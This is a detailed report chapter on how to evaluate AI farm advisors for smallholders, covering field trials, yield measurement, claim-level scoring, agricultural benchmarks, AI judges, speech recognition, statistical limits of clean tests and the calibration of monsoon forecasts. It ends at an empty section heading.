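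Better maps would solve only part of the problem. According to *Fertilizer response and nitrogen use efficiency in African smallholder maize farms*, the available data layers explain less than a third of the variation in how maize responds to fertiliser. An AI advisor with only these data will often be unable to tell a responsive field from an unresponsive one, even if its language model is excellent.

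### Trials on farmers' fields

Nutrient-omission plots measure the response directly. Kihara and colleagues set up trials on 310 fields in five countries, usually with ten 5 m by 5 m plots per field. Some plots got no nutrients and some got nitrogen, phosphorus and potassium together. Three others each left out one of these nutrients, and the rest added manure, lime or minor nutrients to the full mix. At harvest the researchers cut only the middle rows, because plants near the edge may benefit from a neighbouring plot's fertiliser. They then dried and weighed the grain.

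Suppose the full mix gives 3.0 tonnes per hectare. The yield falls to 1.8 tonnes without nitrogen and 2.3 without phosphorus, but stays at 3.0 without potassium. The field needs nitrogen and phosphorus, and money spent on potassium is wasted. In the real trials, leaving out potassium consistently reduced yields at only one site, Mbinga in Tanzania. At Sidindi in Kenya, leaving out phosphorus reduced yields more than leaving out nitrogen, so an AI advisor that always put nitrogen first would have been wrong there.

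Kihara and colleagues left 70 of the 310 fields out of their analysis because of drought, animal damage or mistakes at harvest. This makes sense for a study of soil nutrients. But farmers still pay for fertiliser when drought or animals ruin the crop, so an evaluator should report the results with and without the failed fields.

A trial like this takes up 250 square metres of a farmer's land for a season and needs trained staff, so it can't serve every farmer, but results from a sample of fields can help guide advice for many others. *Science-based decision support for formulating crop fertilizer recommendations in sub-Saharan Africa* uses 871 such trials in Nigeria, Ethiopia and Tanzania to develop a recommendation tool. To test an AI advisor, evaluators could choose a few hundred fields at random and add two plots to each, one following the advisor's plan and the other following the farmer's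 usual practice to estimate what would have happened without the advice.

*The tricot approach* (de Sousa, van Etten and colleagues, 2024) describes a cheaper method for choosing varieties, called tricot, short for "triadic comparison of technology options". Each farmer gets seed of three varieties from a larger set, labelled with codes so that a familiar name can't influence her. She grows them on her own land and reports which did best and worst on yield, drought tolerance and other traits. With ten varieties there are 45 possible pairs, and each farm compares three of those pairs. Software assigns the sets so that results from many farms can be combined into one ranking.

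One farmer's ranking is weak evidence, since one of her three plots may have had better soil. De Sousa and colleagues report that the results become reliable with a large sample, and that tricot costs less than other methods that involve farmers. By 2024, tricot had covered about 150,000 plots. Farmers manage the plots themselves, so it also avoids much of the special treatment that inflated the gains in western Kenya.

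However, rankings don't show the size of the differences between varieties. *Estimating on-farm genotypic performance and variability using ranking data* explains that tricot does not allow ties, so a farmer who sees no difference must still pick a winner. A variety could come first on most farms by a margin too small to pay for its seed. Tricot can show that an AI advisor is recommending a poor variety for a district, but evaluators need harvest weights and prices to calculate how much money farmers lose as a result.

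### Measuring the harvest

The strongest evidence about a field is what it produced. Harvesting and weighing a whole plot is slow, so researchers usually take a crop cut. They mark out a small area, harvest everything inside it, correct the weight for moisture and scale it up to the plot. In *How accurate are yield estimates from crop cuts?*, Kosmowski, Chamberlin and colleagues (2021) compared several versions of the method with complete harvests of the same 237 maize plots in Ethiopia to see which was most accurate.

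| Method | Minutes per plot | Average yield (t/ha) | Correlation with full harvest | Average error (t/ha) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer's prediction | 1 | 5.17 | 0.29 | 2.3 |
| 16 m² square at the centre | 14 | over 6.8 | 0.55 | 1.9 |
| Three 16 m² squares on a diagonal | 41 | over 6.8 | 0.58 | 1.6 |
| 16 m² square at a random spot | 28 | 5.93 | 0.63 | – |
| Random eighth of the plot | 27, plus hired harvesters | 5.85 | 0.81 | 1.1 |
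| Full harvest | 218, plus hired harvesters | 5.95 | 1 | 0 |

The accuracy of a harvest estimate depends more on sampling a random location than on sampling a large area. One randomly placed square tracked the full harvest better than three squares in fixed positions, even though it covered a third as much area. Cutting a random eighth of the plot tracked it best and gave the most accuracy for the money.

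Even that method was off by 1.1 tonnes per hectare on a typical plot, which is more than many fields gain from fertiliser. A crop cut therefore can't show whether advice worked on one farm. If the errors are random, averaging over 100 plots would reduce the error in the average to about 0.1 tonnes per hectare. Measuring more plots would not correct the centre square's error, because it overestimates yields on average.

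Farmers' predictions also understate differences in yield between plots. The regressions that Kosmowski and colleagues report imply that when one plot truly yielded a tonne more than another, farmers predicted a difference of only about 0.3 tonnes. The random square measured a difference of about 0.7 tonnes, and the random eighth about 0.9. If farmers understate changes caused by advice to the same degree, a survey that relies on their estimates would miss most of the gain from good advice and most of the damage from bad advice.

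Farmers can err in either direction. The Ethiopian farmers' predictions were 13% too low on average. In Uganda, *Could the debate be over?* (Gourlay, Kilic and Lobell, 2017) compared farmers' reports with crop cuts and found that farmers persistently overstated their maize yields, especially on smaller plots. Applying a correction from one country to the other would make the error worse.

The right approach to patchy fields is less clear. On Ethiopian maize farms, Kosmowski and colleagues found little sign that uneven growth within a plot made the estimates worse, while *Implications of intra-plot heterogeneity for yield estimation accuracy* found that accuracy fell as plots became more uneven. Until someone resolves this, it seems safer to cut a larger area where the crop is visibly uneven.

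Satellites may make it cheaper to cover many fields. *Eyes in the Sky, Boots on the Ground* (Lobell, Azzari and colleagues, 2019) found that satellite estimates in Uganda explained at least as much of the variation in yields measured by full harvest as farmers' reports or small crop cuts did. Researchers still need to weigh some harvests to check the satellite estimates. Whichever method evaluators choose, they also need to measure a comparison plot or group.

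### Two comparisons of chatbots with local guidance

Field trials take a season, but an evaluator can compare a chatbot's answers with existing local guidance in a day. Durgude's *Can AI Teach Farmers?*, an article from the Borlaug Institute for South Asia (BISA), made this comparison for crop calendars from ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and a chatbot called Julious. Standard practice was to sow on 30 March. ChatGPT suggested 1 March, DeepSeek 15 March, Gemini 1 April and Julious 15 April. Durgude also found that the chatbots often failed to divide fertiliser into several applications, which wastes nutrients, and that the length of their answers to the same question changed from day to day.

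A six-week spread in sowing dates is worrying, but the article is weak evidence about which chatbot is best. It doesn't give the crop, the place or the number of questions. It calls DeepSeek's date the closest to standard practice, although DeepSeek's was 15 days off and Gemini's only two. Standard practice scores a perfect 10 by definition, so a chatbot that improved on it for a particular field would lose points.

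Fanuel, Mahmoud and colleagues (2025), in *AgriRegion*, tried to make a chatbot's answers more local. Their system uses RAG, but ranks each passage by distance as well as meaning:

score = ½ × similarity in meaning + ½ × 1 / (1 + distance)

Distance is normalised, and zero means the user is inside the area the document covers. A local passage with a similarity of 0.8 scores 0.9, so it ranks above a passage with a similarity of 0.9 at a distance of 1, which scores 0.7.

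On 160 farming questions, AgriRegion scored 0.82 on F1, a measure of how many words an answer shares with a reference answer. GPT-4-Turbo, the best of the four ordinary models compared, scored 0.70. AgriRegion's score fell to 0.67 without retrieval and to 0.62 with random documents, so finding relevant passages helped.

It is much less clear that the advice became more locally correct. Fanuel and colleagues print six sample questions, and GPT-4-Turbo gives essentially the same advice as AgriRegion on all six. For instance, both recommend a soil pH of 6.0 to 6.5 for maize, but AgriRegion adds a mention of North Carolina. Such additions can raise a word-overlap score, and an answer with one wrong number can still score high. The models in the comparison are also several generations old.

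All the local material came from North Carolina, a US state with an extensive library of extension documents, which many smallholder regions lack. Every question was about the same region, so the test couldn't show whether AgriRegion would change its answer for a farmer somewhere else. The nearest guide can also be the wrong one. In Embu County, for example, the guide nearest a lowland farmer may be written for the wet slopes of Mount Kenya, when she needs one for dry land.

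### Asking the same question from two places

A paired-location test checks whether an AI advisor changes its advice only when the location calls for it. The evaluator asks the same question twice and changes only the location. The question might be when to plant beans, first on Embu's wet slopes and then in its dry lowlands. The test includes some pairs where the right answers differ and some where they are the same. Without the second kind, an advisor could do well by changing its advice whenever the place name changed.

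| | Right answers differ | Right answers are the same |
|---|---|---|
| Advice changes | Pass, if each answer is right for its place | Fail, unless only the wording changed |
| Advice stays the same | Fail: it is wrong for at least one place | Pass, if the answer is right |

An ordinary accuracy score can hide an AI advisor's failure to account for location. Suppose a test asks for the planting date in pairs of places, with 100 pairs where the right dates differ and 100 where they are the same. An advisor that always gives the national date is right for one place in each of the first 100 pairs and both places in the rest. It answers 300 of the 400 questions correctly, or 75%, but never gets both answers right in a pair where location matters.

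The evaluator should supply the location the way the service normally gets it, whether from the phone's GPS, a registration form or the farmer's own words. Typing exact coordinates into a service that usually knows only the county would make it look better than it is. Some questions are also worth asking with no location. If the answer depends on the place, the AI advisor should ask where the farm is before it recommends anything.

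Chatbots can give different answers to the same question, so the evaluator should ask each question several times from each place. If the advice changes in 15% of repeats from one village and differs in 18% of the pairs of places that should get the same advice, the differences between places are mostly random variation. This variation is still a fault, but better location data won't fix it.

The test is only as reliable as the answers it treats as correct. Pesticide registration works well because the register gives a definite answer on each side of a border. Planting windows work if the two places have clearly different rainfall patterns and the evaluator accepts any date within the window. Fertiliser rates need more care because an interval as wide as 86 to 186 kg of nitrogen means soil tests can't establish that one field needs 110 kg and another 140 kg. To test fertiliser advice, the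 evaluator should pair fields where omission plots have shown a large difference, such as one that responds strongly to nitrogen and one that doesn't respond at all.

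## Testing the answers: benchmarks, expert review and safety checks

The first evidence about a new AI advisor usually comes from grading its answers, which takes days instead of a growing season. Tzachor and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models and agricultural extension services*, had a GPT model write advice for Nigerian cassava farmers, found shortcomings in it, and proposed keeping human experts involved in designing such systems. Newer tests have hundreds or thousands of questions, but Minkoff, Balasubramanian and colleagues, who reviewed them, write that there is still no widely accepted way to assess how accurate or trustworthy AI advisors are. Similar models can do well on one test and badly on another, often because the evaluators grade the answers differently.

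### Scoring an answer claim by claim

Graders could give each answer a single mark out of five, but an answer can be mostly right and still contain one dangerous sentence. DG-EVAL, a method from Digital Green, scores the parts separately. Singh, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory*, describe three steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into single claims, such as one dose or one date. It leaves out greetings and disclaimers.
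2. It compares these claims with a list of facts from an answer that agronomists have checked. The wording can differ, so "three weeks" matches "21 days". A claim that leaves out the dose doesn't match a fact that includes it.
3. It looks for contradictions, such as opposite instructions or numbers that don't overlap. Recommending a different method for the same goal doesn't count as one.

The scores are then:

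recall = facts that the answer covered / facts on the list

precision = claims that matched a fact / claims in the answer

F1 = 2 × recall × precision / (recall + precision)

Suppose a farmer asks how to apply urea, a nitrogen fertiliser, to transplanted rice. The experts' list has five facts: use 120 kg per hectare, split it into two doses, apply the first dose 21 days after transplanting, apply the second at 45 days, and make sure the soil is moist. The AI advisor tells her to use 240 kg per hectare in two doses, to start three weeks after transplanting, and not to spread urea just before heavy rain.

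| Claim in the answer | Fact on the list | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Use 240 kg per hectare | 120 kg per hectare | Contradiction |
| Split it into two doses | Two doses | Match |
| Start three weeks after transplanting | 21 days | Match |
| Don't spread it before heavy rain | None | No match |

The answer covers two of the five facts, so recall is 40%. Two of its four claims match, so precision is 50% and F1 is 44%.

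The double dose and the rain warning lower precision equally, because neither matches a fact on the experts' list. But the double dose would make the farmer buy twice the urea she needs, while the rain warning is good advice that the experts happened to leave out. If they added it, the same answer's recall would rise to 50% and its precision to 75%.

The number of contradictions is a better guide to harm, but it only covers subjects on the list. If the advisor had also recommended a herbicide that kills rice, and the list had no facts about herbicides, that advice would count as just one more unmatched claim.

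### Digital Green's results from Bihar

Singh and colleagues started with 11,966 question-answer pairs from Bihar that agricultural experts had reviewed and corrected. Each answer contained about nine facts. The researchers trained existing language models further on 80% of the pairs, a process called fine-tuning, and kept 1,197 for the test.

| Model | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
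| GPT-4o Mini, original | 26.2% | 64.3% | 37.2% |
| GPT-4o Mini, fine-tuned on expert-checked data | 50.3% | 53.3% | 51.8% |
| GPT-4o Mini, fine-tuned on a larger mixed set | 43.8% | 66.2% | 52.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, original | 13.4% | 94.2% | 23.5% |

Fine-tuning on the expert-checked data nearly doubled recall but reduced precision by 11 points. Llama 3 8B had the highest precision by far, but only because it gave very few facts.

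Some of the gain in recall may come from the fine-tuned model learning which facts these experts usually mention, because the training and test answers came from the same review process. In a blind comparison, agronomists preferred the fine-tuned model's answer on 203 of 308 questions, which suggests that the answers also got better. However, the agronomists could not declare a tie, which may have exaggerated the preference.

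The choice of fact list can reverse the result. The fine-tuned model scored lower than the original (0.68 against 0.72) on FActScore, an older method that checks claims against Wikipedia. Wikipedia has little on growing rice in Bihar, so the experts' list is the better ground truth. But an evaluator who used Bihar's list in a new district could make the same kind of mistake.

The averages also hide low scores in some subjects. F1 was 56% for pest management but only 23% for harvest timing in vegetables. Each of these figures is rough because the 211 questions were spread over 19 combinations of crop and topic, but the overall score is still not a reliable guide for a vegetable grower.

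The result most relevant to safety comes from a test on 200 pesticide questions. The contradiction rate was 1.4% for the fine-tuned system and 3.2% for the original models, or about three contradictions against six. The fine-tuned system also used a second model to put the facts into friendlier language and add precautions. If both were equally prone to contradictions, a split at least this uneven would occur about half the time, so this test isn't enough to conclude that fine-tuning made pesticide advice safer. Singh and colleagues call the result preliminary.

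### Is it worse to leave something out or to get it wrong?

Singh and colleagues accept the lower precision because they think omitting a dose or safety precaution is riskier than including a slightly imprecise recommendation. They are right when the missing fact is part of advice the farmer is about to follow. If an answer names a pesticide but not the dose or the need for gloves, she may spray too much with bare hands.

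When an answer leaves out a whole recommendation, however, a farmer will usually do what she would have done anyway. A wrong recommendation can leave her worse off than if she had received none, as happened to the sesame farmer in Chuzhou.

Recall and precision give a rough idea of how many unmatched claims each answer contains, but they don't show which kinds of omission or error occurred. With nine facts per list, the original GPT-4o Mini would make about 1.3 unmatched claims per answer and the fine-tuned version about 4. According to the paper, however, fine-tuned models give only about 40% more facts per answer, which would put the second figure nearer 2.5. By these estimates, fine-tuning roughly doubled or tripled the number of unverified claims.

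Many of those claims may be true. If 60% of them were, the real precision would be 86% for the original model and 81% for the fine-tuned one, a much smaller gap than in the published scores. Agronomists could check this by reading a few hundred unmatched claims and labeling each as true, irrelevant, wrong but harmless, or harmful. Without this check, the claim that omissions are worse remains a reasonable guess.

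Operators may be able to avoid the trade-off between precision and recall. Fine-tuning on the larger mixed set raised recall by 18 points and precision by two points. Fine-tuning on a mixed set about half as large lowered recall, so size alone doesn't explain the improvement.

### Why agronomists gave higher marks

The AIEP teams got a much more favourable result. Collis and colleagues describe a set of 114 English questions. Agronomists in Kenya and India chose some of them, and others came from common questions among the 28,896 that users had asked. The agronomists wrote reference answers, then rated several language models on correctness, completeness, relevance, and how easy the advice was to understand and act on. The models scored very highly, with no statistically significant differences between them.

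The two results are compatible, because an answer that correctly gives three of the nine expected facts has a recall of 33% but may deserve full marks for correctness. Readers also notice a wrong sentence more easily than a missing one, so they tend to score short, sensible answers higher than a checklist would.

The AIEP questions may also have been easier. Collis and colleagues found it hard to write demanding questions with one right answer, since the answer often depends on the previous crop, the fertiliser already applied or what the farmer can afford. Removing that context leaves general questions, which language models answer well. Such a test would mostly miss the locally wrong advice described in the previous section.

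The lack of significant differences doesn't show that the models were equally good, either. If one model answered 90% of questions well and another 80%, the usual statistical test for two separate samples would miss that difference about four times in ten with 114 questions.

Averaging expert ratings can make harmful answers harder to find. *Fine-Tuning General-Purpose Large Language Models for Agricultural Applications* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes marking answers from 1 to 5 for accuracy, support from evidence, completeness, practicality, safety and willingness to express uncertainty. An answer that got 1 for safety and 5 for everything else would average 4.3. Evaluators would do better to fail any answer with a very low safety mark, whatever its average. Digital Green's reviewers similarly exclude from their training data any answers that recommend banned pesticides or omit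 required safety instructions.

Evaluators should also check the experts' scoring. In Digital Green's process, two reviewers independently score 20% of the pairs, and 10% of each reviewer's queue is made up of previously scored answers, to show whether standards have drifted. Reviewers agreed on more than 90% of doses and application rates, but less often on questions such as organic versus chemical treatment, where several answers may be right.

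### Results for newer models

Most of the models in the Bihar test date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about what a service could do with a current model. They still matter for FarmerChat, which uses fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o Mini.

More than 20 agronomy professionals reviewed nearly a thousand question-answer pairs for the AI-AgriBench benchmark and kept 416, according to the Center for Digital Agriculture (2026) at the University of Illinois. AI-AgriBench's *AI Agribench Blog Post* reports that the leading models, and several farm services built on them, now "saturate" the benchmark, meaning that they score too close to the top for it to separate them.

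Models have more room for improvement on *AgriGym* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a harder test that uses real cases. Each case has a question, photographs and an expert reply hidden from the model. The models could zoom in on the photographs and search for similar cases before answering. On a scale from 0 to 4 for agreement with the expert, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, released in 2026, averaged 2.63 and the older GPT-4o averaged 1.70. Both averages were below the 3 that Luo and colleagues treat as adequate.

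AgriGym tested Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model, and didn't include the strongest models of late 2026, so it doesn't show the limits of current AI. It is also unclear how a second expert would score if graded against the first expert's replies. The result is still relevant to the many farm services that need cheap models to keep down the cost of each answer. It suggests that diagnosing a particular plant from photographs is still much harder for such models than answering a general question in text.

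### Chemical advice, refusals and real questions

Pesticide advice is risky enough to need its own test. *KrishokChat* (Reza, Nimi and Shahid, 2026) presents one in Bengali, built from 284 official publications in Bangladesh. One part has 11,224 questions about treatments such as pesticides and fertiliser. It records the chemicals named in the source so that evaluators can compare them with those in an AI advisor's answer. Reza and colleagues scored models on 346 of these questions, first with no documents and then with the correct passage supplied.

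| Model | Correct, no passage | Chemical errors, no passage | Correct, with passage | Chemical errors, with passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 FL | 43.6% | 15.9% | 51.7% | 4.9% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 38.7% | 9.8% | 54.1% | 4.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.9% | 9.5% | 49.8% | 7.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 13.3% | 2.0% | 41.3% | 4.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4% | 1.7% | 30.6% | 5.5% |

The remaining answers left out the required treatment. Qwen and Llama made few errors without the passage because they seldom recommended anything specific. They recommended more when given the passage, and made more mistakes. Each of the five models made chemical errors in 4% to 7% of answers even when given the right passage, so better retrieval alone would not make a service safe.

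These percentages are not rates of harmful advice. In one example, the source recommends the fungicide mancozeb for rice blast, a fungal disease, but the model recommends carbendazim at 5 grams per litre. This counts as an error because neither the product nor the dose is in the source. An agronomist would need to check whether another official guide allows this treatment. As with DG-EVAL, a true claim can lose points because it is missing from the reference.

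Another part of KrishokChat tests whether a model withholds advice when a message lacks the information needed to give it. If a farmer writes only that leaves are turning yellow, the model should ask which crop she means. If she wants a pesticide for an unidentified pest, the model should decline until someone has identified it. Most models tended to guess instead of asking. GPT-OSS-120B did best, but responded correctly to only 24% of 323 such messages.

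Reza and colleagues also fine-tuned a small model on KrishokChat's answers, and it responded correctly to just one of the 323 messages. They suspect that training on questions that always have an answer taught it always to answer. This is plausible, but the five comparison models don't include the original version of this model, so it may have been bad at refusing before it was fine-tuned. Any operator that fine-tunes a model should run the refusal test before and after.

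A refusal test also needs ordinary questions, since an AI advisor that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score. If a service refuses a clear, answerable question about armyworm, the farmer may lose part of her crop.

To test whether models do as well in real use as on the benchmark, Reza and colleagues collected 1,000 questions from farmers. They got 300 by asking farmers in two districts what they would bring to an extension officer, and the rest from Facebook groups and a farm advice website. Their fine-tuned model had a higher word-overlap score than Gemini on the benchmark's general questions (0.31 against 0.10), but a lower one on the 350 farmers' questions they scored (0.12 against 0.22).

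The scores are low partly because the reference answers are long passages copied from official documents, and a short, correct reply shares few words with them. The reversal in ranking is more informative because both models were scored against the same references.

Tests can become too easy if evaluators write the questions themselves. *Where Does Retrieval Fail?* (2026) studied farm advice in Bengali. Its 200 safety questions used product codes and official variety names, and shared 1.6 times as many words with the source documents as farmers' questions did. This made the right document easier to find. The study also set aside 100 of its 400 farmer questions because annotators could not agree on the right source. Those may be the vague questions that an AI advisor most needs to be tested on.

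### What AI judges can replace

Reading thousands of answers is slow, so many evaluators have another language model grade them. This works well for some purposes. When Luo and colleagues gave an AI judge an expert's reply for comparison, its marks for 40 cases correlated at 0.90 with those of an agricultural expert, compared with 0.92 between two human experts.

Collis and colleagues found less agreement. Their AI judge and the agronomists gave models similar average scores, but the correlations between their scores were only low to medium. One possible reason is that nearly all the AIEP answers were good, so the scores varied little, whereas Luo and colleagues had deliberately chosen cases from across the range of scores. Evaluators can use such a judge to show that a model is good overall, but they can't rely on it to pick out the few bad answers.

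Another common measure, Cohen's kappa, corrects for agreement that would happen by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

*Pezego-HITL* (2026), a study of a pest-advice system for Ghana, reports a kappa of 0.77 between an AI judge and a human expert, and uses this to justify having the judge grade answers to 1,240 simulated questions. If the judge and expert each approved 80% of answers, they would agree on 68% by chance, and a kappa of 0.77 would mean they actually agreed on about 93%. The judge would then disagree with the expert on about 90 of the 1,240 answers. That would be acceptable for comparing two versions of a system, but not if those 90 included most of the dangerous answers.

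A judge can agree with experts on most answers and still miss every harmful one. If 5 of 100 answers are harmful, a judge that approves all 100 agrees with a perfect expert 95% of the time. Evaluators should therefore plant known errors, such as a dose ten times too high or a product banned in the country, and report the share that the judge catches.

An AI judge may also share the tested model's mistakes, because both were trained on much of the same text. If many web pages recommend the wrong herbicide for sesame, the model may recommend it and the judge may approve it. If a model gets 10% of its answers wrong and the judge approves half of those because it shares the same errors, the test will report an error rate of 5%. Adding a second AI judge with similar training would not help much, because it would probably approve the same wrong answers.

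An AI judge may also favour its own answers. Luo and colleagues had GPT-4o and a Qwen model each grade answers from both models, and found no sign that GPT-4o favoured itself. The Qwen judge gave both models higher average scores than GPT-4o did, by 0.30 points for Qwen's answers and 0.15 for GPT-4o's. The difference between these increases could be mild favouritism or chance. The check compares AI judges only with each other, so it could not reveal a mistake that both make.

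Giving the judge an expert's answer reduces the danger of shared mistakes, but doesn't remove it. In KrishokChat, the judge, GPT-4o Mini, was given the reference answer. It scored Gemini's replies to general questions an average of 4.96 out of 5 for helpfulness and almost exactly 5 for safety, even though 37% of them contained numbers that were not in the reference. The questions excluded chemicals, so the high safety scores may be fair, but the judge evidently didn't penalise unsupported numbers much. DG-EVAL also uses a language model to split and match claims, so that model's errors can affect its recall and precision scores.

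### Testing the whole phone call

Most of these tests use typed questions, but many smallholders will speak to an AI advisor over a poor phone line. The AIEP partners recorded 275 hours of speech from more than 500 farmers for their Gikuyu speech model, which did well until they added translation.

Collis and colleagues explain that Gikuyu has no standard writing system, and writers mark certain vowels with a wavy or a straight line. Gikuyu readers understand both, but the translation models produced very different English depending on the mark. The speech model could therefore pass its own test while producing text that the translation models couldn't handle.

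Even a test of speech recognition alone can miss the errors that matter to farmers. The standard measure, word error rate, counts every word equally. In a ten-word question, mishearing either "paddy" or "please" gives an error rate of 10%, but only the first mistake changes the advice. *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition for Indian Languages in Agricultural Contexts* (Chandrashekar, Singh and Pedapudi, 2026) therefore gives farm terms extra weight in its test of 10,934 recordings in Hindi, Telugu and Odia. If "paddy" counted four times as much as each of the other nine words, mishearing it would give an error rate of 31%, compared with 8% for "please".

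An evaluator could find where a spoken service fails by asking the same questions typed in English, typed in Swahili, and spoken in Swahili by farmers on ordinary phones. If agronomists approved 90%, 84% and 66% of the answers respectively (invented figures), translation would account for a loss of 6 points and speech for another 18. The evaluator should grade what the farmer finally hears, and ask some listeners to repeat the dose or date, because a correct answer can still be garbled before it reaches the farmer.

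*Beyond the model* (Kpodo, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of evaluation. The model level, which most benchmarks measure, covers the accuracy of the language model's facts and the quality of its reasoning. The system level covers the whole service as farmers experience it, including speech, translation and the screen. The process level covers how the operator manages risk and involves human experts, such as who corrects the library after a farmer reports a wrong dose.

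A fault at one level can make good work at the others useless. When PxD watched people use one of its apps, many could not find the buttons for temperature, prices and language because they tapped the text labels instead of the icons. A farmer who can't switch from English to a language they understand gets no benefit from a good answer. Kpodo and colleagues also recommend reporting results separately for women and other groups. A speech model that works well for most callers may still fail for nearly everyone who speaks a particular dialect.

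### What a clean test can rule out

Suppose agronomists check 200 answers and find no harmful ones. The true rate of harmful answers could still be well above zero. If the rate is p, the chance of finding none in n independent answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. By the usual 95% standard, the highest rate that the test can't rule out is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

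p ≈ 3 / n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. With no harmful answers in a sample of 200, the rate of harmful answers could still be as high as 1.5%, or 15,000 per million.

| Answers checked, none harmful | Highest rate not ruled out | Harmful answers per million |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% | 15,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

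The upper limit on the true error rate is higher if the test finds errors. Three contradictions in 200 answers, roughly the result for Digital Green's fine-tuned system, are compatible with a true contradiction rate of almost 4%.

The formula assumes that the test questions are a random sample of what farmers ask. If one question in twenty is about pesticides, a random sample of 3,000 will include about 150 of them. Even if the system answers all 150 correctly, its error rate on pesticides, the most dangerous subject, could still be as high as 2%. Evaluators should therefore sample pesticide questions separately and in larger numbers.

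The answers must also be independent of one another. KrishokChat's 11,224 treatment questions come from only 593 source passages, reworded for different dialects and situations. Asking about one passage in six dialects is a good test of whether a model understands each dialect, but a model that has the dose wrong will probably get it wrong all six times.

The limit also depends on graders catching every harmful answer. If they miss half, it doubles from 3/n to 6/n. At five minutes per answer, one agronomist would need 250 hours to check 3,000 answers. An AI judge could check 30,000, with agronomists reading only those it flags. Even if the judge caught only half of the harmful answers, finding none would put the upper limit on their rate at 0.02%, compared with 0.1% for the agronomist working alone. This calculation requires every harmful answer to have the same chance of being caught. If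 the judge makes the same error about a herbicide as the advisory model, it will approve that advice every time, however many answers it checks.

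## Overconfident advice and farmers' reliance on it

An AI advisor that is usually right can still cost farmers money if it sounds just as sure when it is wrong. A farmer who hears that rain is certain will risk more seed than one who hears that it is likely, so evaluators need to check an advisor's confidence as well as its accuracy. An advisor is calibrated if its statements prove right as often as it says they will. For example, when it gives an 80% chance of rain, it should rain about 80% of the time. An advisor is overconfident if it states a recommendation or forecast with more certainty than its record supports.

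### What an overconfident forecast costs

Suppose that sowing early earns a farmer an extra $40 if the first rains hold, and loses her $60 if they fail. If p is the chance that they hold, her average gain is:

p × 40 − (1 − p) × 60 = 100p − 60

Sowing early therefore pays only if p is above 60%. If the forecast is 80%, the farmer expects an average gain of $20, so she sows. But if the rains hold in only half of the years with such a forecast, she loses $10 on average. Without the forecast, she might have waited and lost nothing.

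A forecast can be uninformative without being overconfident. The table compares four invented forecast services in a place where early rains hold in half of all years. The last column gives the Brier score, a measure of forecast error, explained below, for which lower is better.

| Stated chance that the rains hold | How often they hold | Calibrated? | Farmer's average gain per year | Brier score |
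|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 50% | Yes | $0 (she waits) | 0.25 |
| 80% in half of years, 20% in the rest | 80% and 20% | Yes | $10 | 0.16 |
| "Yes" in half of years, "no" in the rest | 80% and 20% | No | $10 | 0.20 |
| Always 80% | 50% | No | −$10 | 0.34 |

The service that gives a "yes" or "no" is as good at telling the years apart as the one that gives 80% or 20%, and this farmer earns the same with both. But a neighbour who buys seed on credit and would lose $240 if the rains failed should sow early only if the chance of the rains holding is above 86%. She would wait if told "80%", but if told "yes" she would sow and lose an average of $16 each time.

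In *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*, Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026) argue for giving probabilities mainly because forecasters can't know every farmer's threshold. They prove that no farmer does worse on average with a calibrated probability than with a yes-or-no message derived from it. The proof assumes that farmers understand the probability. They note that this depends on phrasing and context, so operators need to test the wording on farmers.

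### The Brier score and the reliability diagram

To calculate a Brier score, an evaluator gives each outcome a 1 if the event happened and a 0 if it didn't, subtracts the stated probability, squares the difference and averages the results. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the rains hold and 0.64 if they fail. If the forecaster says p and the event happens with frequency q, the average score is:

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

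The first part is zero if the forecaster is calibrated, so exaggerating can't improve the expected score. The second part is small if the forecaster can pick out years when the event is almost certain or almost impossible. A forecaster who always says 80% when the true probability is 50% has an expected score of 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34.

Because the Brier score mixes calibration with informativeness, evaluators also draw a reliability diagram. They group forecasts with similar stated probabilities and plot the share of each group that came true against the group's average stated probability. A calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal. If a forecaster gives 100 events an 80% chance and only 55 happen, the point falls well below the diagonal, which is a sign of overconfidence.

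Calibration is hard to judge from a small number of forecasts. If a perfectly calibrated service made 100 independent forecasts of 80%, between 72% and 88% of them would usually come true. With 20 forecasts, the range would be about 62% to 98%. This is a serious problem for monsoon forecasts, because the monsoon arrives only once a year in each place and neighbouring places have much the same weather.

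### Choosing India's monsoon forecast

Before India's agriculture ministry sent out its AI monsoon forecasts in 2025, the project team had to decide what counts as the monsoon's arrival. The season's first heavy rain can be a false onset, in which a long dry spell follows and farmers who have already sown may lose their seedlings.

The project therefore used a definition of onset designed for sowing, given on its web page *Forecast Issued* (2025). Onset is the first day of a five-day wet spell with at least the usual rainfall for such a spell in that place. The spell doesn't count if less than 5 mm of rain falls in any ten-day period in the next 30 days. It must also come after the India Meteorological Department (IMD) has declared the monsoon's arrival in Kerala, the state it normally reaches first.

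*Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues, 2026) compares six AI weather models and one conventional physics-based model. The team ran the models on past seasons, starting new forecasts twice a week from May. Many tests instead start a model only shortly before a known onset, which gives it little chance to raise a false alarm. Most of the AI models were trained on weather data from 1979 to about 2018, so the main tests used 2019 to 2024 and, for models that could be run that far back, 1965 to 1978.

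For forecasts up to 15 days ahead in India's core monsoon zone, most models' predicted dates were about two days closer to the actual date than the historical average was. At 16 to 30 days ahead, they were generally no better than the historical average, although some probability forecasts remained useful up to about 20 days ahead.

No model was best on every measure, and the team made its final choice partly for practical reasons. GenCast performed well but took around 100 times as much computing time as the other AI models. FuXi sometimes predicted no onset for a whole summer. The team chose NeuralGCM, from Google, and AIFS, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts.

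### Overconfident models and calibrated messages

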